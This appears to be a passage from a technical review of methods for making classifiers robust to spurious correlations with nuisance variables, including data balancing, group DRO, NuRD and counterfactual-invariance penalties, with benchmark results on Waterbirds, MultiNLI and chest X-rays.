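Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods on four datasets. Two of them contain text. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the nuisance is the presence of words such as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the nuisance is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. Their weighted version samples every group equally often, which also makes the labels equally common. The worst-group accuracies were:

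| Method | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Weighted sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

The three balancing methods differed significantly only on MultiNLI, where group DRO did much better. Sagawa and colleagues had found a similar gap there and thought equal sampling overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, because it trained about seven times faster than group DRO and stayed stable in long training runs.

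Ordinary training does much better on Waterbirds here than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. Idrissi and colleagues chose each model's settings and stopping point by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is kept separate from the training data. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy for these four methods by 10 to 17 percentage points, averaged over the datasets. Recording the nuisance in the validation set therefore mattered more than recording it in the much larger training set.

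*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that balancing the labels by sampling or weighting caused worst-group accuracy to collapse during long training runs on the celebrity faces and CivilComments. The likely cause is overfitting to the smallest group within the rarer label, such as the 1,387 blond men among the faces. Balancing the labels by discarding data does not repeat those examples or give them more weight.

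Another option, which takes less computation, is to train the whole network normally and then retrain only its last layer on separate data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why this had seemed to help even without balanced data. They varied the ratio of small groups to large ones from 0.05 to 1 in both stages. Retraining helped significantly only when the separate data were better balanced than the original training data. Balance therefore explained most of the benefit, although on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

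Last-layer retraining on balanced data performs about as well as group DRO and needs nuisance values only for the separate set. *SAGE* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 92.9% for last-layer retraining and 89.9% for group DRO on Waterbirds, and 88.3% and 88.9% respectively on the celebrity faces. The ranking on Waterbirds is uncertain because results for the same method vary between papers. Idrissi and colleagues measured 87.1% for group DRO, while *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4%, as Sagawa and colleagues also found.

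*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives each example its own weight instead of one weight per group. On Waterbirds, images whose backgrounds fall between land and water keep a relatively high weight, even if the bird is in its usual setting. The method uses recorded groups only for validation, but its worst-group accuracy matches or exceeds that of several methods that use them throughout training.

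### Generating the missing combinations

An analyst can generate more images of cows on snow instead of heavily weighting the few in the training data. Puli and colleagues train a generative model of p(x | y, z), draw labels and nuisances independently, and generate an input for each pair. The method requires the label and nuisance for each training example, and enough data to model whole images.

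The generator may respond weakly to the nuisance once the label is fixed, so that a request for a cow on snow still produces grass. Its images may also differ from real ones in ways that affect the classifier. On Waterbirds, classifiers that Puli and colleagues trained on generated images did no better than chance on real photographs, possibly because the generator had only a few thousand examples to learn from. Generation also can't fully replace overlap, because the generator has to extrapolate to any pairing missing from its training data.

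*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) edits real photographs, so it does not have to generate the animal. This approach suits a nuisance that occupies its own part of the image, which the scanner traces in X-rays do not.

### Models of natural variation

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, train on a range of conditions instead of trying to match the nuisance-randomised distribution. Their model of natural variation, G(x, δ), takes an image x and a setting δ and returns the image under different conditions. For example, it can add light or heavy snow to a photograph of a road sign while keeping the sign the same. The classifier then learns from the hardest version of each image:

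minimise over θ: E[max over δ of loss(θ; G(x, δ), y)].

For simple changes, such as rotation or a new background colour, an analyst can write G directly. For weather, Robey and colleagues learn G from two collections of images, such as clear scenes and snowy ones. The images need no labels, and the two collections can show different scenes. A network separates each image's content from its conditions, then combines the content with new conditions to produce an image like those in the second collection.

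Finding the hardest δ exactly is impractical, so they propose three approximations. The first samples several settings and keeps those with the highest loss, the second follows the gradient to settings with higher loss, and the third trains on random settings without looking for the hardest. In one test, they learned G from images of road signs with no snow and light snow, then trained a classifier on labelled images without snow. The classifier was 70.7% accurate in the heaviest snow. Ordinary training reached 60.9%, even though it also used labelled images with light snow.

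A model of natural variation can also transfer to new kinds of object. Robey and colleagues trained a model of brightness changes on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, then used it to train a classifier on 50 other classes. Accuracy on brightened images rose from 26.9% to 53.0%. On foggy images, it rose from 8.7% to 24.6%, but a method that mixes standard image distortions, without learning a model of fog, reached 29.1%.

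This approach needs examples of the variation but not the nuisance value for each labelled image, and it only protects against changes that G can produce. G may also change the label, because it learns to make its output resemble the second collection as a whole. If the snowy photographs show mostly penguins and the grassy ones mostly cows, turning cows into penguins would improve the match, so the two collections should contain similar mixes of labels.

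Training on altered images encourages a classifier to give the same answer under different conditions but doesn't require it to. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) makes this invariance an explicit constraint. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, applies the method to data including tissue slides and satellite images.

### When balanced data are not enough

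Even exact balance doesn't guarantee a model that ignores the nuisance. Schrouff and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits, using the colour of a noisy strip at the top of each image as the nuisance. In the simplest case, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6% on data where colour and label were independent. When they added a second nuisance, a green cross whose position also correlated with the label, balancing the colour alone gave only 55.5%.

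Balancing is also less suitable when the input causes the label, as when readers vote on a review's helpfulness. In that case, it can create a new dependence between the nuisance and the parts of the text that the nuisance doesn't affect. Schrouff and colleagues found that balancing raised worst-group accuracy on reviews from 9.2% to 39.9%, but overall accuracy on data without the nuisance-label correlation rose only from 55.8% to 58.3%.

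A mixed feature, which depends on both the label and the nuisance, causes a different problem. In another version of the digit task, the label and nuisance were each 0 or 1, and the strip was blue if either was 1 and red otherwise. After balancing, the nuisance does not predict the label. But a red strip always means label 0, and a blue strip means label 1 two thirds of the time, so a rule that uses only the strip's colour is 75% accurate. The colour remains informative in any balanced dataset where both nuisance values occur. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on the balanced data from this task, and its worst-group accuracy was zero on images without the mixing.

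## Learning a representation that ignores the nuisance

A model trained on balanced data can still use a mixed feature, such as the coloured strip that depended on both the label and the nuisance. To prevent this, training also has to restrict what the model computes from the input. Nuisance-Randomised Distillation (NuRD), which Puli and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this by penalising any information about the nuisance in the representation.

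### How a mixed feature survives balancing

Puli and colleagues built a small test case in which both input features are mixed. The label y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The nuisance z is a number from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is a when y = 1 and −a when y = 0. The input has two parts:

x1 = y − z + noise with variance 9

x2 = y + z + noise with variance 0.01

Each value of a gives a different member of the nuisance-varying family. In training, a is 0.5, so z tends to be higher when the label is 1. In the test data, a is −0.9, so z tends to be lower.

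In balanced data, z carries no information about the label and adds noise with a variance of about 1.25 to both features. The total noise in x2 is still far smaller than in x1, so a model fitted to balanced data relies mainly on x2.

That reliance becomes a problem when z again depends on the label. As y goes from 0 to 1, the label raises x2 by 1 and the nuisance changes it by 2a on average. The total change is 2 in training, 1 in balanced data and −0.8 in the test data. A high value of x2 therefore indicates label 1 in training and label 0 at test.

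Adding the two features cancels the nuisance, because x1 + x2 = 2y + noise. This sum rises by 2 with the label whatever the value of a. A hand calculation gives the following accuracies for linear rules fitted to each dataset, compared with the sum:

| Rule | Training data | Balanced data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to training data: 0.1 · x1 + x2 | 85% | 70% | 39% |
| Fitted to balanced data: 0.22 · x1 + x2 | 84% | 71% | 46% |
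| Sum: x1 + x2 | 63% | 63% | 63% |

Balancing raises the relative weight on x1 from 0.1 to 0.22, but cancelling the nuisance would take a weight of 1. The balanced rule still does worse than random guessing on the test data. *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution* (Puli, 2024) describes this as a general feature of such shifts, under which both ordinary training and balancing can do worse than random guessing. The sum avoids this failure but loses 8 points on balanced data and more than 20 on data like the training set.

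### Uncorrelating representations

We can recognise a mixed feature by checking whether the nuisance helps predict the label once the feature is known. When x2 is 1.5, for example, the label is almost certainly 1 if z is 0.5 and almost certainly 0 if z is 1.5. In balanced data, z alone gives no information about the label, but it gives a great deal once x2 is known. It adds nothing once x1 + x2 is known.

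Puli and colleagues call a representation r(x) uncorrelating if

y is independent of z, given r(x), under the nuisance-randomised distribution p⊥.

By this definition, x1 + x2 is uncorrelating and x2 is not. The definition refers only to the balanced distribution, so an analyst can apply it without data from the places where people will use the model.

An uncorrelating representation isn't necessarily useful. One that gives the same value for every image is uncorrelating. So is one that records only the background, because the background carries no information about the animal in balanced data.

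### Why the predictor is never worse than ignoring the input

A predictor that uses an uncorrelating representation has a guarantee on its average log-likelihood for every member of the family. Average log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, averaged over examples. A model that ignores the input does best by giving each label a probability equal to its overall frequency, p(y). For two equally common labels, this scores log 0.5, or −0.693.

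The predictor in question is p⊥(y | r), which gives the label probabilities in balanced data for each value of the representation. Because r is uncorrelating, these probabilities stay the same when z is also known. Bayes' rule then gives

p⊥(y | r) = p⊥(y | r, z) = p(y) · p(r | y, z) / p⊥(r | z),

where p⊥(r | z) is the average of p(r | y, z) over the labels. Nothing on the right-hand side changes between members of the family. The label frequencies are the same throughout, and p(r | y, z) follows from p(x | y, z), which is also the same.

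Dividing both sides by p(y), taking logarithms and averaging over the examples in member D gives the predictor's gain over ignoring the input:

gain on D = average over (y, z) from p_D of KL(p(r | y, z) ‖ p⊥(r | z)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is never negative. The link between nuisance and label affects only the weight of each combination of y and z in the average. The gain is therefore an average of non-negative numbers, so it can't be negative. The argument fails for x2 at the first step, because p⊥(y | x2) and p⊥(y | x2, z) differ.

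Accuracy has no such guarantee. For example, a representation could encode the background, along with a beak in 10% of penguin pictures on grass and horns in 10% of cow pictures on snow. It is uncorrelating because it contains the background. A picture on grass without a visible beak shows a cow with probability 0.526, so the predictor labels it "cow". It labels a picture on snow without visible horns "penguin".

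Now suppose that nearly all cows stand on snow and nearly all penguins on grass. The predictor is right only about 10% of the time. Its average log-likelihood is about −0.672, still higher than −0.693, because its predictions are certain when right and close to 50/50 when wrong.

### Why one representation can be best everywhere

Uncorrelating representations differ in how well they predict. For example, an animal's whole shape might predict better than the presence of horns. Puli and colleagues prove that the best choice doesn't have to depend on the test distribution.

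Their theorem concerns a maximally blocking representation, r*. Once r* and the nuisance are known, no other uncorrelating representation adds information about the label. A cut-out of the animal without its background is their example. If such an r* exists, and is itself uncorrelating, three results follow:

- On every member of the family, r* performs at least as well as any other uncorrelating representation.
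- Under the balanced distribution, no uncorrelating representation has more mutual information with the label than r*.
- Any uncorrelating representation with as much information about the label as r* performs equally well on every member.

This follows from the formula for the gain, which contains one divergence for each combination of label and nuisance. Any other uncorrelating representation r adds no information about the label beyond what r* provides, so the pair (r, r*) has the same divergence as r* alone. A pair can't have a smaller divergence than one of its parts, so the divergence for r* is at least as large as that for r in every combination. The gain for r* is therefore at least as large as that for r, however the combinations are weighted.

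On the balanced distribution, the gain equals the mutual information between the label and the representation. If r has the same average gain as r* on this distribution, and never a higher gain in any combination, then their gains must be equal in every combination, and therefore on every other member of the family.

The theorem is useful in practice because one search on balanced data finds the representation that is best across the family. A representation that keeps only the number of legs would tell cows from penguins as well as one that keeps the whole animal, since the rest of the body adds no information about which of the two it is once the number of legs is known.

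"Best" here means best among uncorrelating representations. When the test data resemble the training data, a model that uses mixed features can do much better (84% against 63% in the Gaussian example). A model that receives the nuisance at test time can also do better. The input and nuisance together are uncorrelating and maximally blocking, and in the Gaussian example, subtracting z from x2 would reveal the label almost perfectly. NuRD is for the more common case in which the nuisance is recorded for training but unavailable later.

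### How NuRD trains a model

NuRD first balances the data and then trains two networks against each other:

1. **Balance the data.** The analyst computes cross-fitted weights as in the previous section, or generates inputs for randomly paired labels and nuisances.
2. **Set up the predictor.** One network computes r(x) from the input and then the label probabilities from r(x).
3. **Train the critic.** A second network receives triples of label, representation and nuisance. Some are genuine, and the others contain a nuisance value from a different example. The critic learns to tell them apart.
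4. **Update the predictor.** The predictor changes so as to predict the label better and to reduce the critic's estimate of how much information the triples carry about the nuisance.
5. **Repeat.** The critic trains again on the new representation, and the two networks continue to alternate.

The critic is needed because mutual information is hard to compute directly for a long list of features. Let c be the probability the critic assigns to a triple being genuine, when half of the triples it receives are genuine. The ratio c/(1 − c) then estimates how much more likely that triple is in the balanced data than it would be if the nuisance were independent of the label and representation. The average logarithm of this ratio over genuine triples estimates the mutual information. If the critic cannot distinguish genuine triples from the others, c is 0.5, the ratio is 1 and the estimate is zero.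 If c is 0.8 for every genuine triple, the ratio is 4 and the estimate is two bits.

The predictor maximises

average of log p(y | r(x)) − λ · I((y, r(x)); z)

over the balanced data, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Puli and colleagues used λ = 1 in all their experiments and trained the critic for one or two passes through the data between updates of the predictor.

This schedule matters because a critic trained on an earlier representation may miss nuisance information in the current one. A weak critic may also miss it, so an estimate near zero can mean either that the representation contains little nuisance information or that the critic failed to detect it.

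To choose between trained models, the authors set aside 20% of the training data and compared the models on the same objective, computed on a balanced version of this held-out data, so they needed no examples from the test distribution.

### Why the penalty covers the label and representation together

The definition of an uncorrelating representation suggests a simpler penalty, I(y; z | r(x)), the information the nuisance adds about the label once the representation is known. Puli and colleagues started with this penalty but found that training could get stuck.

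Training can get stuck at the difference x2 − x1, which equals 2z + noise and so contains the nuisance but nothing about the label. The conditional penalty there is zero, because in balanced data z gives no information about y, whether or not we know this difference. The representation is useless for prediction, but a small step towards x1 + x2 makes it a mixed feature. The penalty then grows by more than the prediction improves, and training moves back. The authors plotted the objective for a similar Gaussian example and found local peaks at multiples of x2 − x1 and the highest points at multiples of x1 + x2.

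One remedy is to start with a small λ and raise it gradually, but then someone has to choose the schedule. The authors instead required the label and representation to be jointly independent of the nuisance. The joint penalty splits into two parts:

I((y, r(x)); z) = I(r(x); z) + I(y; z | r(x)).

The first part penalises any trace of the nuisance in the representation, so it penalises x2 − x1, which the original penalty did not. The second part is the original penalty.

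Joint independence also gives the stronger guarantee that a predictor based on the representation has the same accuracy on every member of the family. In balanced data, joint independence means that the representation has the same distribution for every nuisance value once the label is fixed, so the label and representation have the same joint distribution on every member. The representation that recorded the background with an occasional beak or pair of horns fails this condition.

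The stricter condition matters especially when the nuisance is part of the input, as an image border is. The whole image then meets the conditional requirement automatically because it contains the nuisance, so a network could pass on every pixel without incurring a conditional penalty. The joint penalty still requires the network to discard information about the border.

A representation that is independent of the nuisance can lose useful information. Suppose an animal's shape is easy to read in bright photographs and hard to read in dim ones. A good predictor would trust the apparent shape less in dim light, but a representation independent of brightness can't carry the information needed to do so. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that uncorrelating representations can predict better than fully independent ones in some families. They prove only that, among representations that meet the joint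 condition, the most informative one is the best.

### The original experiments

Puli and colleagues compared NuRD with ordinary training on the Gaussian example and on their versions of Coloured-MNIST, Waterbirds and the chest X-ray data. The image border again served as the nuisance for the birds and X-rays, and the most intense pixel, which reveals the colour, served for the digits. Accuracies on the reversed test data, averaged over ten runs for each method, were:

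| Task | Ordinary training | NuRD with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussians | 39% | 58% |
| Coloured-MNIST | 10% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 66% | 83% |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 37% | 61% |

The Gaussian task used 10,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The authors report 62% accuracy for x1 + x2, the best linear uncorrelating representation. A hand calculation gives about 63%. The sum has means of 0 and 2 for the two labels and a noise variance of 9.01, so a threshold at 1 is right with probability Φ(1/√9.01), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Chance variation in a test set of 2,000 could easily account for the difference.

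NuRD's accuracy of 58% is close to this limit, and 12 points above the 46% calculated for a linear rule fitted to balanced data. But NuRD was 71% accurate on data like the training set and 66% accurate on balanced data. A representation independent of the nuisance would have given the same accuracy on all three datasets, so NuRD's representation still depended partly on the nuisance.

On Coloured-MNIST, the corresponding scores were 75%, 74% and 75%, which match the ceiling set by the randomly flipped labels. However, the task is a weak test of the penalty, because weighting alone should in principle be enough. Colour and digit are separate features, and colour stops being useful once the data are balanced.

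On Waterbirds, NuRD reached 85% accuracy on data like the training set, 81% on balanced data and 83% on reversed data. All three are well above the 66% that ordinary training reached on reversed data, but below the 90% reached by a model trained on balanced backgrounds. Puli also plots accuracy on Waterbirds and pneumonia for pairings between the training pattern and its reverse. Accuracy falls quickly with ordinary training as the pairing moves away from the training pattern, but not with NuRD.

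The pneumonia result is the weakest. The authors shrank the X-rays to 32 × 32 pixels, which may have removed faint signs of disease. The bird and X-ray test sets each held only 400 images, so sampling error alone gives an accuracy of 61% a margin of about five points either way. That margin is small enough to distinguish 61% from both 37% and the 50% expected from guessing.

All the figures in the table come from weighting. The version that generates new inputs also reached 58% on the Gaussians, but it averaged only 68% on Coloured-MNIST. Its models scored 80% on held-out generated digits, above the 75% possible on real ones, probably because the generator made the digit agree with the label more often than it does in the real images. This version also failed on Waterbirds, as described earlier.

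### Later results

Puli and colleagues later improved on the 2021 scores in *Nuisances via Negativa*, where they used NuRD to reach the 87.2% on Waterbirds given earlier. That is within three points of the model trained on balanced backgrounds.

For X-rays, they moved to images of 224 × 224 pixels, 49 times as many pixels as the originals. They also replaced pneumonia with an enlarged heart, because pneumonia detection performed poorly even when the nuisance was known. NuRD's 81.7% on the new task is therefore evidence that the method works on full-sized X-rays, but not that the pneumonia problem was solved. An enlarged heart shows up as a change in shape and size, which is easier to see than the patchy signs of pneumonia.

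Researchers have also used NuRD to detect inputs that belong to none of the classes in the training data. A detector built on an ordinary classifier might accept a photograph of a fox because it shows familiar grass. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath replaced the ordinary classifier with one trained by NuRD. This improved detection substantially, including in cases where classifiers trained with other methods for handling distribution shift had not helped. A conference talk, *Robust anomaly detection using NuRD* (2023), applied the same idea to particle physics, where the mass of a jet (a spray of particles from a collision) can cause an anomaly detector to flag known physics as an anomaly.

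Interest in generated data has also returned as image generators have improved. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) combines generation with self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from images without labels. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) combines generation with weighting, as Puli and colleagues had suggested. It uses cross-fitted weights to correct what a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, learns to predict at each step. A doubly robust estimate stays correct if either the weights or the baseline model is accurate. This could help when correlations are strong, because weights are then noisy and generators have few examples of the rare pairings.

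Another approach removes the nuisance from a representation that a network has already learned. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) estimates which directions in the representation encode the nuisance and which encode the label, then removes the nuisance directions. The method's worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded that of several weighting methods on Waterbirds, the celebrity faces and MultiNLI, but it did worse on Waterbirds and the faces when the correlation was very strong (a 95% pairing). This is probably because so few training images break the pairing that the two sets of directions are hard to tell apart. Methods that edit representations therefore depend on the rare combinations, as weighting does.

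*Meta Learning not to Learn* (McConnell, 2025) provides the clearest later evidence about the critic. It returns to the Gaussian example but triples the label's effect, which raises the accuracy of x1 + x2 from about 63% to 84%. McConnell trained models that learn from a handful of examples and compared a representation learned with weights and a critic against x1 + x2. The two did about equally well on shifted data, and both did far better than a model without either correction. The learned representation did slightly better than x1 + x2 on data like the training set, which suggests that it kept a little of the nuisance.

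A second experiment showed that such a remnant can do harm. McConnell added an offset to both features that varied from task to task, and gave some models the offset as an input. With the standard critic, this improved performance on data like the training set but worsened it on shifted data, although it should have helped on both. The problem disappeared when McConnell replaced the learned representation with x1 + x2, so the remaining nuisance was the likely cause. The offset makes the nuisance easier to recover from an imperfect representation, and the model can then exploit it. When the critic was given the offset too, the penalty also applied to nuisance information recovered this way, and the offset then helped on both kinds of data.

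## Choosing an independence penalty that fits the causal direction

NuRD penalises nuisance information on balanced data, where the label and nuisance are independent. In the original data they are dependent, and a penalty applied there has to account for that. A model that ignores the background will still predict "cow" more often on grass, because most of the cows are there. Penalising all dependence between its predictions and the background would therefore penalise correct predictions. In other datasets, that penalty is the right one. The choice depends mainly on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

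### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues derive the choice from a requirement on individual predictions. Let x(z) be the input that would have arisen if the nuisance had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

f(x(z)) = f(x(z′)) for all nuisance values z and z′,

except perhaps on inputs with a total probability of zero. Suppose the task is to predict a film's star rating from a review, with genre as the nuisance. The predicted rating for a review of a romantic comedy must then equal the prediction for the review that the same viewer, with the same opinion, would have written about a horror film.

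Nobody can check this requirement on ordinary data, because the viewer wrote only one of the two reviews. Editing the text gives a rough substitute for the other, but swapping one actor's name for another doesn't change everything that genre affects. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for consequences of this requirement that an analyst can test on recorded data.

### Three testable conditions

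A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only x⊥, the part of the input that the nuisance does not affect. If x⊥ is independent of the nuisance, the predictions must be too. The causal graph shows when this independence holds:

| Causal direction | Source of the association | Predictions must be independent of the nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Confounding or selection | Given the label |
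| Input causes label | Confounding only | Outright |
| Input causes label | Selection only, if purely spurious | Given the label |

In the first case, genre can be associated with x⊥ only through the rating, for example because fans of romantic comedies rate all films generously. Genre and x⊥ are therefore independent among reviews with the same rating.

In the second case, helpfulness votes on product reviews, the type of product affects both sentiment and votes. Sentiment is independent of x⊥ across the whole dataset, but the two become dependent among reviews with the same label. Suppose book reviews are mostly positive, and a review gets many votes if it is clear or if generous book buyers read it. An unclear review with many votes is then probably about a book, and so probably positive. Clarity and sentiment are therefore correlated among helpful reviews, although they are unrelated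 overall. A conditional penalty would discourage the model from using clarity, which is a legitimate feature.

An example of the third case is a website that displays only reviews that are positive or have many votes. An unclear review on this site is probably positive, because it probably has few votes. This link between clarity and sentiment disappears among reviews with the same number of votes, because clarity affects selection only through the votes. The association must be purely spurious because, if sentiment also changed the votes through the text, fixing the votes would create a new link. The theorem gives no condition for problems where the input causes the label and both confounding and selection are present.

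Choosing the wrong condition can reduce accuracy. In the collection of 1,000 animals, a perfect classifier meets the conditional requirement but not the marginal (outright) one, because it labels 90% of the pictures on grass as cows and 10% of those on snow. To meet the marginal requirement, a classifier must label the same proportion as cows on both backgrounds. As with the disease that was more common in men than in women, forcing equal rates causes errors, and here it limits accuracy to 60%.

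Fairness research uses the same conditions when the nuisance is an attribute such as sex or race. Marginal independence is called demographic parity, and independence given the label is called equalised odds. The two usually conflict. Veitch and colleagues suggest that one could use the causal structure to choose between them, but leave open whether that would be ethically sound.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

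To turn these conditions into penalties, we need a number that measures how much two sets of predictions differ. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference in averages that any function ω from a chosen class can produce between two distributions, P and Q:

MMD(P, Q) = max over ω of [average of ω under P − average of ω under Q].

Comparing only the average predictions would miss a difference in their spread, but a rich enough class of functions detects any difference. Researchers usually define the class by a kernel k(a, b), a similarity score that is 1 when two predictions are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared distance then has a simple formula:

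MMD² = average k within the first group + average k within the second group − 2 × average k between the groups.

Suppose a model gives every picture on grass a 0.9 probability of showing a cow and every picture on snow a 0.1 probability, and that k(0.9, 0.1) = 0.2. Then MMD² is 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6. If half of the predictions on each background are 0.9 and half are 0.1, the average kernel value is 0.6 both within each background and between the two, so MMD² is zero.

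The marginal penalty is the MMD between predictions for the two nuisance values. The conditional penalty measures this distance separately for each label and adds the results. Training minimises the prediction loss plus λ times the penalty, which the algorithm recomputes on each batch.

Unlike NuRD, this approach doesn't require a critic, but it needs several examples of each nuisance value. For a nuisance with m values, Makar and colleagues suggest comparing every pair, which takes m(m − 1)/2 distances, or one for two hospitals and 4,950 for a hundred. Like subsampling, the method is unsuitable when the nuisance is an image border.

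### Why the conditions are not sufficient

A model can pass these tests without being counterfactually invariant, because the tests check distributions of predictions rather than individual predictions. Suppose half the animals face left, regardless of species and background, and a model answers "cow" only for left-facing animals on grass and right-facing animals on snow. It gives that answer half the time for each species on each background, so it meets both conditions, yet changing the background would reverse every prediction. This model is useless, but a more accurate one might have the same flaw if it applied this rule only to blurred pictures.

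A model can also pass the test while the nuisance still affects its predictions if some values of the nuisance never occur in the training data, or if the causal graph omits a common cause of the nuisance and the input. Veitch and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of data without counterfactual examples.

*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which generates a version of an image with one variable altered and adds a training term that penalises changes in the predictions of variables that should have stayed the same. The term applies to each example separately, but it depends on a correct causal graph and a generator that changes only what it should.

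### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

To test the conditions in practice, Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT with each penalty at various strengths. They began with the Amazon reviews in which artificial endings on common words encode the nuisance. Swapping these endings produces the true counterfactual, which is exactly the text that the other nuisance value would have given. The label was whether the review gave a high star rating. Reviewers write the text to explain their rating, so the conditional penalty matches the causal direction.

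With the conditional penalty, swapping the endings changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. A strong marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but it made accuracy very low.

The next experiment used real sentiment, with the star rating as a proxy. In one task, the model predicted helpfulness votes, which the text causes. In the other, it predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which is a property of the product that affects the text. Swapping positive adjectives for negative ones, and vice versa, tested how sensitive the predictions were to sentiment. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions more stable in both tasks. On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made them less stable than they were with no penalty.

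The matching penalty also improved accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed. In training, positive sentiment went with a positive label in 30% of cases. When this figure rose to 80%, the unpenalised helpfulness model did worse than chance. Models with a low matching MMD did better after this change, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. The correlations in these tests were partly artificial. The helpfulness test used different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews to produce the intended correlation.

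The sentence pairs in MultiNLI provide a test with an unplanned correlation. Annotators wrote each sentence to fit a given label, so the label came before the text, and they often used negation words for contradictions. As expected, the conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy with little loss of overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty gave no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every example, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

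### Combining weights with a marginal penalty

Makar and colleagues also study problems where the label causes the input, but they use a marginal penalty. This works because they first balance the data with the weights p(y)p(z)/p(y, z), which they apply to both the prediction loss and the MMD. After weighting, half of the pictures on each background show cows, so a perfect classifier predicts "cow" equally often on both and incurs no penalty.

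As in *Nuisances via Negativa*, they assume that the input always determines the semantic features, x*. In balanced data, x* is independent of the nuisance and the best predictor uses only x*, so the penalty doesn't exclude that predictor. They also prove a bound for when some dependence remains. If the MMD on balanced data is at most τ, and the representation determines the label, then the average loss on any member of the nuisance-varying family exceeds the loss on balanced data by less than 2τ. The bound also requires a technical condition on the class of functions in the MMD.

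If the representation did not have to determine the label, a classifier could be right 90% of the time on grass and 60% on snow while answering "cow" equally often on both. The marginal penalty on its predictions would be zero, but its accuracy would vary with the share of animals on snow. When the representation does determine the label, making the representation independent of the nuisance also makes the label and representation jointly independent of the nuisance, as NuRD requires.

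Weighting alone would give the right predictor with unlimited data, but its estimates are noisy in small samples. The penalty reduces this noise by ruling out many predictors that depend on the nuisance. For a linear model, it limits how much the model relies on the difference between the average picture on land and the average picture on water. In a version of Waterbirds, the penalty improved performance even when the training data were balanced.

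The authors also tested pneumonia detection on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the nuisance. They removed healthy women from the training data until 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test data, sex did not predict pneumonia. The AUCs, averaged over five runs, were:

| Method | Shifted data | Data like the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.71 |
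| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Marginal penalty only | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Conditional penalty only | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The combination beats weighting alone by about three standard errors but beats the conditional penalty by less than two, so the evidence that it improves on the conditional penalty is weak. Results from ordinary training varied widely between runs, which may explain its low score on data like the training set.

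The conditional penalty should have suited this problem, but Makar and colleagues suspect that small batches made it unreliable. In a batch of 100 pictures from the animal collection, the penalty would have to compare about five cows on snow with 45 cows on grass.

A model can also overfit the MMD penalty, so that dependence seems to vanish on the training data but remains on new data. The paper therefore selects models in two steps. It first discards any model whose weighted MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero, then chooses the best performer from the rest. A small held-out set makes the first step easier to pass, because real dependence is harder to distinguish from noise.

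### How NuRD's condition relates to the conditional penalty

NuRD's joint penalty and the conditional penalty have the same goal. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I((y, r(x)); z) = I(y; z) + I(r(x); z | y).

In balanced data, the label and the nuisance are independent, so the first term on the right is zero. The joint penalty is therefore zero exactly when r(x) is independent of z given y.

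If the representation r is independent of the nuisance z given the label y, then p(r | y, z) doesn't change with z. This distribution, like p(x | y, z), is the same on every member of the nuisance-varying family, so conditional independence on balanced data implies conditional independence on every member. An analyst can therefore test for it on the original training data, without weights, as long as every nuisance value occurs with every label. Marginal independence doesn't carry over. A representation that is marginally independent of the background in balanced data will usually be correlated with it in the original data, because the representation predicts the animal and the animal predicts the background.

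The two methods can still produce different models, because a penalty rarely reaches zero in practice. On the original data, any remaining nuisance information helps to predict the label, so minimising the prediction loss tends to preserve it. The nuisance alone doesn't help to predict the label on balanced data.

### When invariance discards useful information

Puli and colleagues object that counterfactual invariance can exclude the best predictor. In their example, the input contains a feature b and the sign of the nuisance. b matches the label 90% of the time when the nuisance is negative and 50% of the time when it is positive, so the best predictor relies on b only when the nuisance is negative. This predictor is 70% accurate if both signs are equally common, and it does no worse than chance on any member of the family.

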